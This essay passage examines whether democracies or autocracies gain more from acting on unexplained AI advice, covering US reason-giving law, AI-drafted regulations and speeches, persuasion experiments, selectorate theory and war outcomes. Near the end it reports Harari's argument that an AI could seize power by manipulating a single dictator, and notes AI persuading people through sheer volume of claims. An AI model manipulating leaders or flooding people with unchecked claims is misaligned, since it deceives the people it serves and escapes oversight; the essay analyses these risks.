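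Other limits weaken the rule further. The Court said that an agency may have unstated reasons in addition to the one it gives, and that officials may come into office with a policy in mind and look for support for it. Courts usually give the agency another chance to explain, and the government gave up on the census question partly because it had to start printing the forms. The rule also doesn't apply to the president in the same way. When the Court upheld the immigration order in *Trump v. Hawaii*, it knew that Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign, but it asked only whether the order could plausibly rest on national security. European Union law also forbids institutions to use a power for a purpose other than the stated one, but claimants need objective and consistent evidence of the hidden purpose, and they rarely have it.

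An AI adviser could make pretext harder to prove. Ross needed another department to write him a letter, which involved emails, phone calls and colleagues who could testify. A minister working alone could get a polished rationale from a chatbot in an afternoon. But the chatbot may keep a log that a judge can demand, as the government found in the humanities grants case. Officials who know this may use a private account.

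A leader can also lawfully use a reason found after the advice was given. Suppose the adviser recommends the closure on Monday, and by Wednesday the agency's staff have found a true and sufficient reason for it, such as a cluster of unexplained fevers in a foreign port. If that evidence persuades the agency head and she signs on Thursday, she has acted on that reason, even though the recommendation prompted the search for it. She must find the reason before she signs, because a court won't consider reasons that came later. She gets the 100 without deceiving anyone, so a minister with a few days to spare should always try this before settling for screening.

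### Justifications in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation has shown how quickly officials might produce reasons if nobody insists that they search for them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write federal regulations with a version of Google's Gemini AI model. A staff member who attended a demonstration the month before recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Another remembered him describing most of what goes into the preambles of the department's rules as "word salad".

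The preamble contains the explanation that judges read in arbitrary-and-capricious review. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should be able to produce a draft rule within 20 minutes, and that the department needed only a "good enough" rule, not a very good one. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

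It is unclear whether courts would accept such reasons. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, the lawyer Jordan Ascher (2026) points out that an agency making a rule must also keep an open mind on important questions and fully defend any model it relies on. He thinks there are reasonable but untested arguments that officials can't meet their duties by proofreading a machine's output. These arguments have the advantage of applying even to a sensible rule. A challenger would still have to know that the agency had used AI, so Ascher wants advocates to demand disclosure in court and in their comments.

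Australian law comes closer to requiring officials to think for themselves. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, a case about a proposed bridge near land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The minister had relied on a summary of the objections. The judges held that his statutory duty to consider the objections required him to "apply his own mind", and that considering somebody else's view of them was not enough. Pasquale would extend this to reasons that a machine writes. His example is Nevada, where officials planned to use a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment benefits and cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would still sign every ruling.

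The port minister might pass the Australian test if she read the evidence and the importers' objections herself, even though she couldn't follow the forecast. She would fail it if she signed a justification she hadn't read. Pasquale admits that it is very difficult to tell these cases apart afterwards. He cites Adam Samaha, a law professor who considered "thoughtfulness audits" and doubted they would work, partly because somebody would first have to define what counts as a rubber stamp.

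The reasons might be persuasive as well as quick. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, to change British people's minds about policy in text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they did well. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with either a debater or an AI system. Compared with a conversation about something neutral, talking with a debater moved opinion by 8.3 points, and talking with an AI system moved it 4.6 points more than that.

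The difference seems to come from the number of claims. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had since been coached. Across the groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no bearing on whether they thought their partner had made things up.

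Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that would matter little to a minister who needs support only for a ten-day closure. Her ministry could put a chatbot on its website to argue with each importer and dockworker individually. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because the participants were paid to take part and heard only one side. During a port closure, people would also hear from epidemiologists on television, and the opposition could run its own chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides had the best systems, influence might pass to the companies that built them, which could decide what positions their models will argue for.

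Politicians already use AI to write some of what they say. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used Pangram, a detection tool, to analyse British parliamentary debates. It found that AI had drafted one in ten of the words, up from almost none in 2024, though ministers and party leaders rarely gave such speeches. CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026) reported that the same tool flagged up to 20% of what Canadian MPs said in the Commons in late 2025. The Conservative MP Luc Berthold said he used AI for research and added, "If the sentence is really good, I will probably put it and use it."

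Written announcements may matter more for the port, since they are one way British ministers tell Parliament what they have decided. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on British statements from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. It flagged at least one paragraph in 15% of the statements published in the first four months of 2026, none of which disclosed AI use. The classifier makes mistakes, and it flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021, when hardly anyone could have used an AI writing tool. When the researchers ran it on whole statements, where false alarms were very rare, it flagged about 2% of those from 2026.

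In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Joe Allen (2026) ran 300 recent contributions to the Welsh parliament through the AI-text detector Pangram. It flagged 14.3% of them, including ministers' prepared responses, and none of 300 from before ChatGPT.

These figures measure who drafted the words. A minister may agree with every sentence an AI system wrote for her, as ministers have long agreed with what their civil servants write. But AI drafting removes a check, because a civil servant who drafted a false reason for closing the port would know it was false and might object or talk to a journalist.

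### What an insincere reason commits a minister to

A reason that the minister gives in public limits what she can do, even if she doesn't believe it. The political theorist Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who have to defend a selfish proposal in public must describe it as serving everyone, and then often have to change the proposal to fit the description.

If the minister says that ships from three ports carry the disease, journalists will ask for the test results. She will have to quarantine the crews of those ships, stop flights from the same cities or explain why not, and reopen the port if the crews are healthy. If she lets in ships from one of those ports during a real outbreak there next year, an importer will quote her earlier statement. An adviser that recommended the closure to favour a rival port's owner would probably have trouble supplying a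 story that held up under this scrutiny. Requiring a public reason therefore screens out some bad advice even when the reason is insincere.

The filter also screens out some good advice, since the closure in the example is worth 100 and a false story for it might not survive checking either. It works only if somebody checks. The participants in Hackenburg's experiments mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones in 15 minutes, but a committee with a week and its own epidemiologists might. Courts took 15 months over the census, but the facts there were about what officials had said to one another, and finding out whether a sailor is ill takes much less time.

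AI weakens the filter in one way. A minister working alone might think of three cover stories and find that each contradicts something on the record. A capable system could try thousands and return one that fits every published fact. Opponents could use a similar system to look for contradictions, but it wouldn't find any in a story chosen to fit those facts. They would need new facts, so testing the crews would do more to expose her than arguing would.

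The minister could keep her reason vague so that nobody can test it. Nobody can refute her if she says she is acting out of an abundance of caution, but that justifies screening ships and is a poor reason for stopping all trade for ten days. To justify the closure, she needs a serious and specific claim, which others can usually check.

The public can usually test a reason serious enough to justify a closure, but not if the reason is secret. If the minister says that an intelligence source has warned of an epidemic and that she can't discuss it, only people with security clearance could find out that no such source exists, and only if they ask to see the report.

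## Whom autocrats must answer to and how they use AI advice

A minister who claims a secret source has to satisfy only the few people cleared to question her. Many autocrats are in a similar position all the time. The public can't vote them out, but a party committee or a group of generals might remove them. The comparative claim therefore depends on who can remove an autocrat and whether those people ask for reasons.

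Suppose the port is in an autocracy. The ruler orders it closed, state television announces the closure, and no reporter asks why. But the admiral whose officers take a cut from every container will want to know why the money has stopped, and the harbour master still has to turn the ships away.

### The supporters a ruler has to keep

Selectorate theory is the best-known account of whom a ruler depends on. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe any government by the size of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is a large share of it. According to an earlier essay by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues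 (2001), S is also large in autocracies that hold rigged elections, because any citizen has some chance of rising to influence. In monarchies and military juntas, only a small part of the population has that chance.

The size of a leader's winning coalition (W) affects how the leader spends public money. Suppose a ruler has $100m to spend on staying in power. Dividing it among 1,000 supporters gives each $100,000, which may well buy their loyalty. With ten million supporters, each would get only $10, so the ruler would do better to spend the money on something that benefits everybody, such as keeping out an epidemic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect leaders with larger coalitions to put more emphasis on effective public policy.

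The ratio W/S affects how loyal supporters are. A supporter who helps a rival into power has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the rival's coalition. If a ruling party has a million members and its leader needs the support of 1,000 of them, that chance is one in a thousand, so supporters tend to stay with a leader who blunders. In a junta where any 51 of 100 officers are enough to keep power, the chance is about half.

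In the port example, this suggests that the admiral would ask for money before asking for an explanation. The ruler could make up the admiral's lost income for ten days and never mention the adviser. But by the same reasoning, the ruler has less cause to close the port at all. If the epidemic would mostly kill people outside his coalition, and the closure would take money from people inside it, he may ignore a forecast he fully believes.

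*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the theory is for studying autocracies, because its two central concepts are hard to apply in countries without working formal institutions for replacing the ruler. Nobody outside North Korea can say with confidence who belongs to Kim Jong Un's winning coalition. Counting supporters also leaves out what they can do. Three generals who each command troops can demand more of a ruler than 3,000 officials whom he appointed and can dismiss.

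### Backing down in front of an audience

Research on international crises has looked more closely at how supporters punish a leader. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which two leaders can each attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down faces a penalty at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down. Its threats are also easier to believe, because the other side can see the penalty for retreating.

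A good explanation can reduce that penalty. Survey experiments have found that Americans punish a president less for dropping a threat if he justifies the retreat, for example by saying that it is in the national interest. But suppose a leader has publicly threatened to seize a disputed island unless a neighbour leaves it, and an adviser with a perfect record recommends, without saying why, that he drop the threat. A president who took the advice would have no explanation to offer for a humiliating retreat. An autocrat would have an easier time, provided that nobody could punish him for retreating.

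The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that the people around many autocrats can punish them for backing down from a threat. Trying this alone is dangerous, so plotters need to know that others will join them. They can learn this if the ruler doesn't control the secret police, and they will want to act only if their careers can survive his fall. His threats gain credibility only if foreign governments can also see that he is vulnerable.

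The Soviet Communist Party met these conditions after Stalin's death. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues secured the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not control, and removed him. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts. *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, then condemned hare-brained schemes and hasty decisions without naming him. Military governments can work the same way, because officers owe their rank to the armed forces more than to one man. In Argentina, junta members ousted three leaders between 1976 and 1983.

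Personal dictators such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Kim Il Sung in North Korea control the security services and decide who gets government jobs. Kim once purged 17 of the 26 members of his politburo, and those who remained could not ask him to explain his orders.

Weeks tested her argument on nearly 1,600 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She measured how often the threatened state responded with military action, which suggests that it doubted the threat. After she accounted for military strength, alliances and geography, the estimated probability of a military response was about 27% when the threat came from a democracy, a single-party state or a monarchy whose ruling family shares power. It was 37% for military regimes and 48% for personal dictators, though the difference between 27% and 37% could be due to chance.

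Later work has weakened this evidence. In 2012, researchers who compiled a new set of military threats found no link between a country's type of government and whether its threats worked. In 2017, other researchers corrected errors in Weeks's data and found no difference between regimes in how often states resisted. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that regime type matters, as do a free press, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and old rivalries between states.

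Weeks's account of who can remove an autocrat is the part of her work most relevant to the port, and it doesn't depend on her figures. The ruler who closes the port has made no threat to back down from. But colleagues who could punish a retreat could also punish a closure that seems to achieve nothing. A party leader who relied on advice they couldn't explain would be open to the same charge of hastiness that Khrushchev faced.

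The autocrat would probably want something to tell the politburo. He has an advantage over an elected minister in that he can show the log of 300 forecasts to two dozen people in private, take questions for an afternoon and make them share responsibility for the decision. But he could learn little from their silence, since a colleague who thinks the closure is a mistake may stay quiet and use it against him later.

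China is hard to place on this scale. It is a single-party state, and for decades after Mao its leaders shared power more than he had. But under Xi Jinping, it abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. As a party state moves closer to personal rule, fewer people can safely ask the leader for reasons.

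### The duty to give reasons in Chinese law

Ordinary Chinese officials have legal duties similar to those of American regulators. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) discuss a hypothetical local authority that refuses a Ms Tramp a licence to sell newspapers from a kiosk after an AI program advises against it. Article 38 of China's Administrative Licensing Law would require the authority to explain its refusal and tell her how to challenge it.

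The statute is vague about how full the explanation must be, but a Zhejiang provincial court has asked for more than general warnings. In 2021 it ruled on the Yuyao city housing bureau's refusal of a gas business licence. The bureau stressed that liquefied petroleum gas was flammable, explosive and relevant to counter-terrorism, and that it could not lower its standards, but the court found that it had produced no evidence that the application failed to meet them. The Supreme People's Court later chose the case for its official gazette, which Zußner and Wang read as a sign of approval. On the same reasoning, an official could not refuse Ms Tramp just because a reliable program had flagged her. The authority would have to say which legal standard she failed and how.

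China also has a counterpart to the American *Chenery* rule. Its agencies may not defend a decision in court with evidence they collected after making it. If a machine alone had refused Ms Tramp, officials could not write the reasons later. The Personal Information Protection Law would also let her reject the refusal and ask for a decision with human involvement. The authority could keep an algorithm secret if it proved that it was a state or trade secret. But Zußner and Wang argue that neither kind of secrecy should cover the factors behind the system or a general account of how it works, because otherwise the authority could decide licences through a process that outsiders cannot examine.

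These duties do not apply to the people who would close a port. The Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing complaints about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, where American law also relaxes some duties, and about orders that bind the public in general. The State Council, China's cabinet, can seal parts of the border during an epidemic, and an importer could not challenge such an order in court. The importer also could not sue the Communist Party, whose leaders would make the decision before the State Council acted, because the party is not an administrative agency.

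Chinese law therefore requires a licensing clerk in Yuyao to give an applicant more explanation than the country's leaders must give anyone who uses its ports. US law also requires more explanation from agencies than from the president, but the president still has to face Congress, reporters and elections.

### Announcements and decisions

Several autocracies have said that they use AI advice in government. Showing that a decision followed the advice requires knowing what the system recommended, when, and what officials would have done otherwise. Governments rarely publish any of this.

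The most prominent announcement came from the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the boards of federal bodies and government companies. He said it would support decision-making, analyse decisions immediately and give technical advice. Two months earlier the Cabinet had approved an office that would use AI to help write and revise laws. Officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

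As described, the system is only an adviser, since it has no vote and carries nothing out. No public account appears to describe a recommendation it has made to the Cabinet, let alone one that ministers followed against their own judgement. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements whether ministers consult it every week or ignore it. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund went further in October 2025 by giving an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. The public cannot tell whether that vote has ever changed an outcome either.

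Chinese local governments offer better evidence of use, though for more routine work. In early 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, cities and districts across the country announced that they had installed it. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" for 240 kinds of task, such as correcting the format of documents and sending residents' complaints to the right office. The district claimed that the system corrected formatting with more than 95% accuracy and cut checking time by 90%. It also required each system to have a human guardian to supervise it.

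These are the district's own figures, and local officials had a motive to publicise them, since Xi had invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with business leaders that February. The figures are still evidence that staff were using the system. They provide little evidence about advice to leaders, because no mayor has to defend a corrected margin to anyone. National guidelines issued in October 2025 are closer to the port case, because they list help with disaster warnings among the government uses of large AI models. They treat the models as assistants to officials and direct agencies to guard against false statements the models produce.

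In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Busy or nervous judges therefore had an incentive to agree with the system, since agreeing required no extra explanation. That December the Supreme People's Court said that AI may only assist judges, who remain responsible for their rulings. Neither the newspaper report nor the court's statement shows how many judgments the system changed.

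Chinese military writers discuss unexplainable advice more directly. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. Many of the writers doubted that the technology was ready, and some worried that commanders would not trust systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The armed forces still have a strong reason to want machine advice. Their own publications carry complaints about the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

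In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed to have built a DeepSeek-based system that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. That claim is about speed in a laboratory, and neither it nor the journal articles show that a Chinese commander has acted on a machine's recommendation. The articles do show that people who don't answer to voters may still want an explanation. An officer who expects his superiors to blame him for a sunken ship has reason to ask why the system recommended sending it there.

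Outsiders often can't see how democracies use AI either. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, note that the Netherlands lists only 5% of its reported government AI systems in its public register. But Dutch journalists and members of parliament can ask about the rest.

### Bad news that never reaches the adviser

The port adviser needs data on sick people to forecast an epidemic, and many officials in an autocracy have a motive to hide cases. During the Great Leap Forward in 1958, Chinese officials eager to please Mao reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the real one. The state based its share on the false figure, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

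Better technology did not remove the motive to withhold bad news. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a network through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals there deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the network.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make this problem worse. Democratic leaders learn from elections, courts and a free press when their policies are failing. An autocrat has silenced most such criticism, and an AI system trained on his government's records will absorb what his officials wrote to please him. Its advice then presents his own assumptions as objective findings. He acts on them, and his actions produce more records that seem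 to confirm them.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has found support for part of this argument in automated censorship. The more a government represses people, the less they reveal in the posts used to train its censorship systems, and the worse those systems become at spotting dissent.

One reply is that an AI system can use data that doesn't come from officials. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite images of their night lights, and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% would appear as 2.7%. An adviser with access to satellite images, ship movements and sewage samples might detect an outbreak that a provincial governor was hiding. Farrell, Newman and Wallace were also writing just before ChatGPT appeared. Language models like it learn from text written all over the world, much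 of which no single country's censors have touched.

This reply works better for making forecasts than for testing them. The 300 checks depend on a record of what happened, and in an autocracy that record may come from the same hospitals that hide cases. If the adviser forecast no outbreak and a hospital concealed one, the forecast would look correct. A system could get a perfect score by learning to predict what officials will report. The ruler would therefore have much less reason than the democratic minister to trust 300 correct forecasts.

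### Forbidden answers and the fear of dependence

Rulers also limit what a system may say. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Mark and Morison write that the Chinese government sees algorithmic decision-making as a "stability risk", while the European Union sees a "trust deficit" and the United States an "innovation gap". In 2025 an American government evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The evaluators worked for a rival government, but the direction of the result is unsurprising given the rules.

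The 2023 rules do not cover systems that organisations use only internally, so the leadership could lawfully have a franker adviser than the public has, but engineers might be afraid to build one. In May 2022 the head of the World Health Organization said that China's zero-Covid policy was unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. Engineers who saw this might hesitate to deliver a system that told Xi the same thing. If they trained it to avoid the subject, it would fail without warning when an honest adviser would be most useful.

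An autocrat might also fear his adviser. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI trying to take power in the United States would have to manipulate Congress, the courts and many other people, whereas in a dictatorship it might only need to manipulate one paranoid man. He compares such a ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what reached him. The adviser at the port has no aims of its own, but the people who built it or choose its data could control what the ruler hears, as Sejanus did. Advice without reasons would help them, since nobody could examine its grounds and notice that something was wrong.

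Party and military regimes have some protection against misleading AI advice, because several powerful people could each consult a different system and compare the answers. A personal dictator has usually got rid of anyone who could do that. Many autocracies would also have to buy their AI adviser abroad, so a foreign company could alter it or cut it off. Fear of dependence already shapes policy on AI hardware. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, citing security risks. There is no public case of a ruler refusing an accurate AI adviser for such reasons, so for now the argument rests on the motives rulers would have.

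### What the public will accept

People outside the coalition can't vote the ruler out, but they can stop cooperating. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that AI mainly benefits autocracies because nobody oversees them. Most of their evidence concerns surveillance in China, where recorded incidents of public dissent have kept rising despite facial-recognition cameras and automated censorship.

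Their account of 2022 bears on the port more directly, since the government was then closing whole cities to stop a disease. Months of growing frustration led to the "white paper" protests, in which some demonstrators criticised the central leadership. The government dropped most of the restrictions in early December. The protests were only part of the cause, because the virus was already spreading fast and the economy was suffering. But officials had explained the policy constantly, and many people had supported it at first. An unexplained closure might lose support much sooner, though closing one port for ten days burdens people far less than months of lockdowns.

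People in less democratic countries seem more willing to accept AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. In countries scoring five points higher, people rated their acceptance of AI, their trust in it and its trustworthiness about 0.7 to 0.9 of a point lower on average, on scales of up to seven points. Adjusting for income, age, education and familiarity with AI shrank the gap to between 0.2 and 0.3 of a point, and for trust it was no longer statistically significant. The overall pattern remained when China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt were left out.

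They suggest that people who live with opaque decisions get used to them and ask for fewer explanations. If so, an autocrat's public would object less to unexplainable advice than a democratic public would. But the data can't show that the political system causes the difference, and 47 countries are few for separating its effect from those of other differences between countries. The survey asked about AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking of translation apps. Some people in autocracies may also give the answers that seem safest, especially about a technology their government promotes.

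An experiment in China examined more directly who should have to explain AI decisions, and to whom. Researchers asked 978 people to imagine that an AI system had calculated their welfare payment and that staff at the social security bureau would confirm it. The researchers varied who would have to answer for mistakes (the AI system, the company that built it or the officials who used it) and who would supervise the responsible party (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants then rated how fair, acceptable and trustworthy the arrangement was.

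Participants gave the highest ratings when the officials had to answer for mistakes and the lowest when the AI system did. Chinese citizens, like voters in democracies, apparently want a person to take responsibility. The differences were small, with reported gaps in trust of about 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The participants were also younger than the general population, averaging about 30, and needed a basic understanding of AI to take part. A welfare payment matters personally to its recipient, and nobody in the story had made a mistake yet.

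The participants preferred citizens as supervisors, followed by political leaders and then experts. The researchers had expected experts to rank higher, and they suggest that people in China see experts as connected to the government and as sharing its priorities. If so, an autocrat who closed the port could not reassure the dockworkers by putting epidemiologists on television, even if they all agreed with him.

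## Whether freedom from giving reasons is an advantage

An autocrat who has paid off the admiral can close the port sooner than an elected minister could, even when the adviser is wrong. Whether his freedom from giving reasons is an advantage depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much those errors harm him.

### The duty as a filter

The reason-giving duty works like a filter between the adviser and the decision. It stops some good advice, because nobody can find a reason for it that stands up to questions, and it stops some bad advice in the same way. Suppose that the adviser is right with probability p, that acting on right advice gains B, that acting on wrong advice loses L, and that doing nothing is worth 0. A leader who follows every recommendation can expect each one to bring in

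pB − (1 − p)L

If the filter lets through a share a of the good advice and a share b of the bad, the expected value becomes

paB − (1 − p)bL

Let B be 10, L be 50, a be 0.6 and b be 0.2. The loss from a mistake is then five times the gain from a success, and the duty blocks 40% of the good advice and 80% of the bad.

| How often the adviser is right | Leader follows everything | Leader must give reasons |
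|---|---|---|
| 80% | −2.0 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| 98% | 8.8 | 5.7 |

Following everything becomes the better policy at about 91%. Without the duty, the leader gains an extra (1 − a)B on average when the adviser is right and loses an extra (1 − b)L when it is wrong. Freedom therefore pays when

p ÷ (1 − p) > (1 − b)L ÷ (1 − a)B

With these numbers the right-hand side is 40 ÷ 4, so the adviser has to be right more than ten times for each time it is wrong.

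The break-even point rises with the loss from a mistake. If that loss were 500, as it might be for a mistaken first strike, the adviser would have to be right 99% of the time. The break-even point also rises if the leader has a decent fallback. A minister who can't defend closing the port can still screen ships. If screening is worth 4 when the warning is true and does almost no harm when it is false, the break-even point rises from its original level to 94%.

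Invented reasons weaken the filter without necessarily moving the break-even point. If the filter then lets through 90% of the good advice and 80% of the bad, the break-even is still 91%. But the duty adds only 0.1 at 90% reliability instead of 0.4, and subtracts 0.8 at 98% instead of 3.1.

The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 assume that the filter separates good advice from bad. That is reasonable if the minister's staff have time to look for evidence, because they are more likely to find a sick sailor when the warning is true. If the adviser gives no reason and nobody can find one, a strict duty to give reasons blocks all of its advice. The choice is then between following the adviser and doing nothing, and following it is better if it is right more than 83% of the time. The duty is therefore hardest to defend when advice is completely unexplainable, because it then blocks good and bad advice alike.

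Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, studied the same trade-off in organisations. Two reviewers look at a project and can tell each other only yes or no. Suppose that each, judging independently, approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve, 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones go ahead. If either can approve alone, 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones do. Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy. The term can mislead here, because it also covers a democracy whose cabinet and legislature must both agree.

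They test whether a second review is worthwhile by imagining that the two reviewers have disagreed. The second review is useful if projects with a split verdict would lose money on average, but not if they would make money. At the port, a split verdict means the adviser recommends closure but everyone who asks for a reason is unconvinced. The minister needs to know how such cases usually turn out, but the adviser's log contains only three forecasts of an outbreak that the experts did not expect.

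### Nobody knows how often the adviser is right

The model requires a value for p, which nobody has for rare decisions. The adviser would have to make 32 similar recommendations in a row without a mistake before the minister could be 95% confident that it beats the 91% break-even. If the loss from a mistake were 500, it would have to make about 300. The minister needs a longer record when a mistake would be worse, but decisions with very bad possible outcomes tend to be the rarest.

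Two governments using the same adviser may also get different values of p. Suppose an autocrat's adviser is right only 88% of the time because officials hide bad news, while a democracy's is right 95% of the time. The autocrat follows all the advice and expects 2.8 per decision. The democracy expects 5.2 with its filter and would expect 7.0 without the duty to give reasons. The duty lowers its expected payoff by 1.8 but still leaves it well ahead of the autocrat. Democracies could therefore lose something by giving reasons without falling behind autocracies.

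Autocracies may also be easy to misjudge from outside. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares a country to a fortune run by investment managers. One manager may earn the same average return as fifty, but the results will vary much more. Sah's examples are Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, which did very well, and Idi Amin's Uganda, which did very badly. He argues that people who cite Singapore and South Korea as evidence for strong rulers forget that most developing countries had concentrated power in those decades and that most did poorly. Similarly, if ten autocrats followed their AI advisers on everything, the rest of the world might judge the practice by the two who did best. Sah adds that very bad results can do lasting damage, for example when a country loses access to credit and has to abandon half-built projects.

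### What wars show

War offers a historical test, because governments of every kind have started wars and outsiders can usually tell who won. In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam (2002) argue that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because they need the public's consent. An elected leader who starts a war and loses it will probably lose office, so she starts only wars she is confident of winning. A dictator can use repression to survive a defeat, so he can take more risks.

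They report that democracies have won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815. An earlier test, Reiter and Stam's *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998), covered wars between states from 1816 to 1982. It found that democracies that started wars were significantly more likely to win them. Democracies that were attacked were also more likely to win, but the relationship was weaker. A filter on which wars a country starts would produce that difference, since a country can't choose when others attack it.

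In *Western democracies are actually pretty good at war*, the economics blogger Noahpinion doubts that dictators fear defeat less than elected leaders do, since an American president who loses a war might lose an election, while Mussolini lost his life. The blogger suggests a simpler explanation for democracies' success in war: ordinary people like war less than leaders who stay in bunkers, so countries where the people have more control tend to fight only when they expect to win or have no choice.

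Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, counted the wars again and found similar totals. Leaving out draws, democracies won 23 of 28, and the more democratic side won 36 of 51. But he argues that such totals mislead. They can treat the Second World War as a single democratic victory, although in 1940 Germany quickly defeated a group of democracies about as strong as itself. Many winners were also much more powerful than their opponents. Desch cites a count in which the stronger side won nearly 71% of wars between states from 1800 to 1998, about as often as the more democratic side won in his own count.

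Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, restores wars that ended in draws to the analysis and finds that democracies are then no longer significantly more likely to win, whether they started the war or were attacked. He also examines one of those draws, the Vietnam War. Lyndon Johnson's officials knew that sending more troops would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate. Johnson sent them anyway, partly because he believed that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme, the Great Society. In that case, the need for public support did not prevent a bad war and may have helped to cause it.

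Reiter (2010) replies in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* that Vietnam is perhaps the exception that proves the rule, and quotes Downes as saying he does not claim such cases are common. Reiter also re-examines four wars that Desch had raised, including Poland's invasion of Ukraine in 1920 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. He finds that in each war the decision to attack was popular, the political opposition approved it, and the attacker won.

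Downes seems right to count the draws, because a government that fights to a stalemate suffers most of the harm of a defeat. If the result depends on leaving draws out, it only weakly supports the filter. But the dispute is about whether democracies choose their wars better than dictatorships or no better. Neither critic argues that the need for consent makes democracies worse at war, and Desch says explicitly that it gives them no particular advantage or disadvantage.

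Even if Reiter and Stam are right, the record covers only half of the question. It includes the wars that governments fought, but not those that a democracy would have won but never started, which correspond to the good advice that the filter blocks. In the earlier example, when the adviser is right 90% of the time, 96% of the acts that get through the filter succeed. When the adviser is right 98% of the time, 99% of them succeed, although the duty to give reasons does a lot of harm at that accuracy. A high success rate therefore shows that a filter is selective, but not that it is worth having. The data also count a war as won if a country achieved its military aims by the end, whatever followed, so they may include victories in wars that the country should not have fought.

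Lake (2026), in *The Iran Catastrophe*, uses the theory to explain the American attack on Iran. President Trump did not ask Congress for authorisation and did little to explain the war to the public. Lake argues that a debate would probably have prevented the war, since intelligence agencies had predicted that Iran could disrupt the world's oil supply by closing the Strait of Hormuz, as it then did. He considers the war a clear American defeat. However, this is an opinion piece, written during a ceasefire by one of the scholars who developed the theory, and his claim about what a debate would have done cannot be tested. Congress debated the invasion of Iraq in 2002 and authorised it on the basis of weapons that turned out not to exist.

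### Secrecy and learning from mistakes

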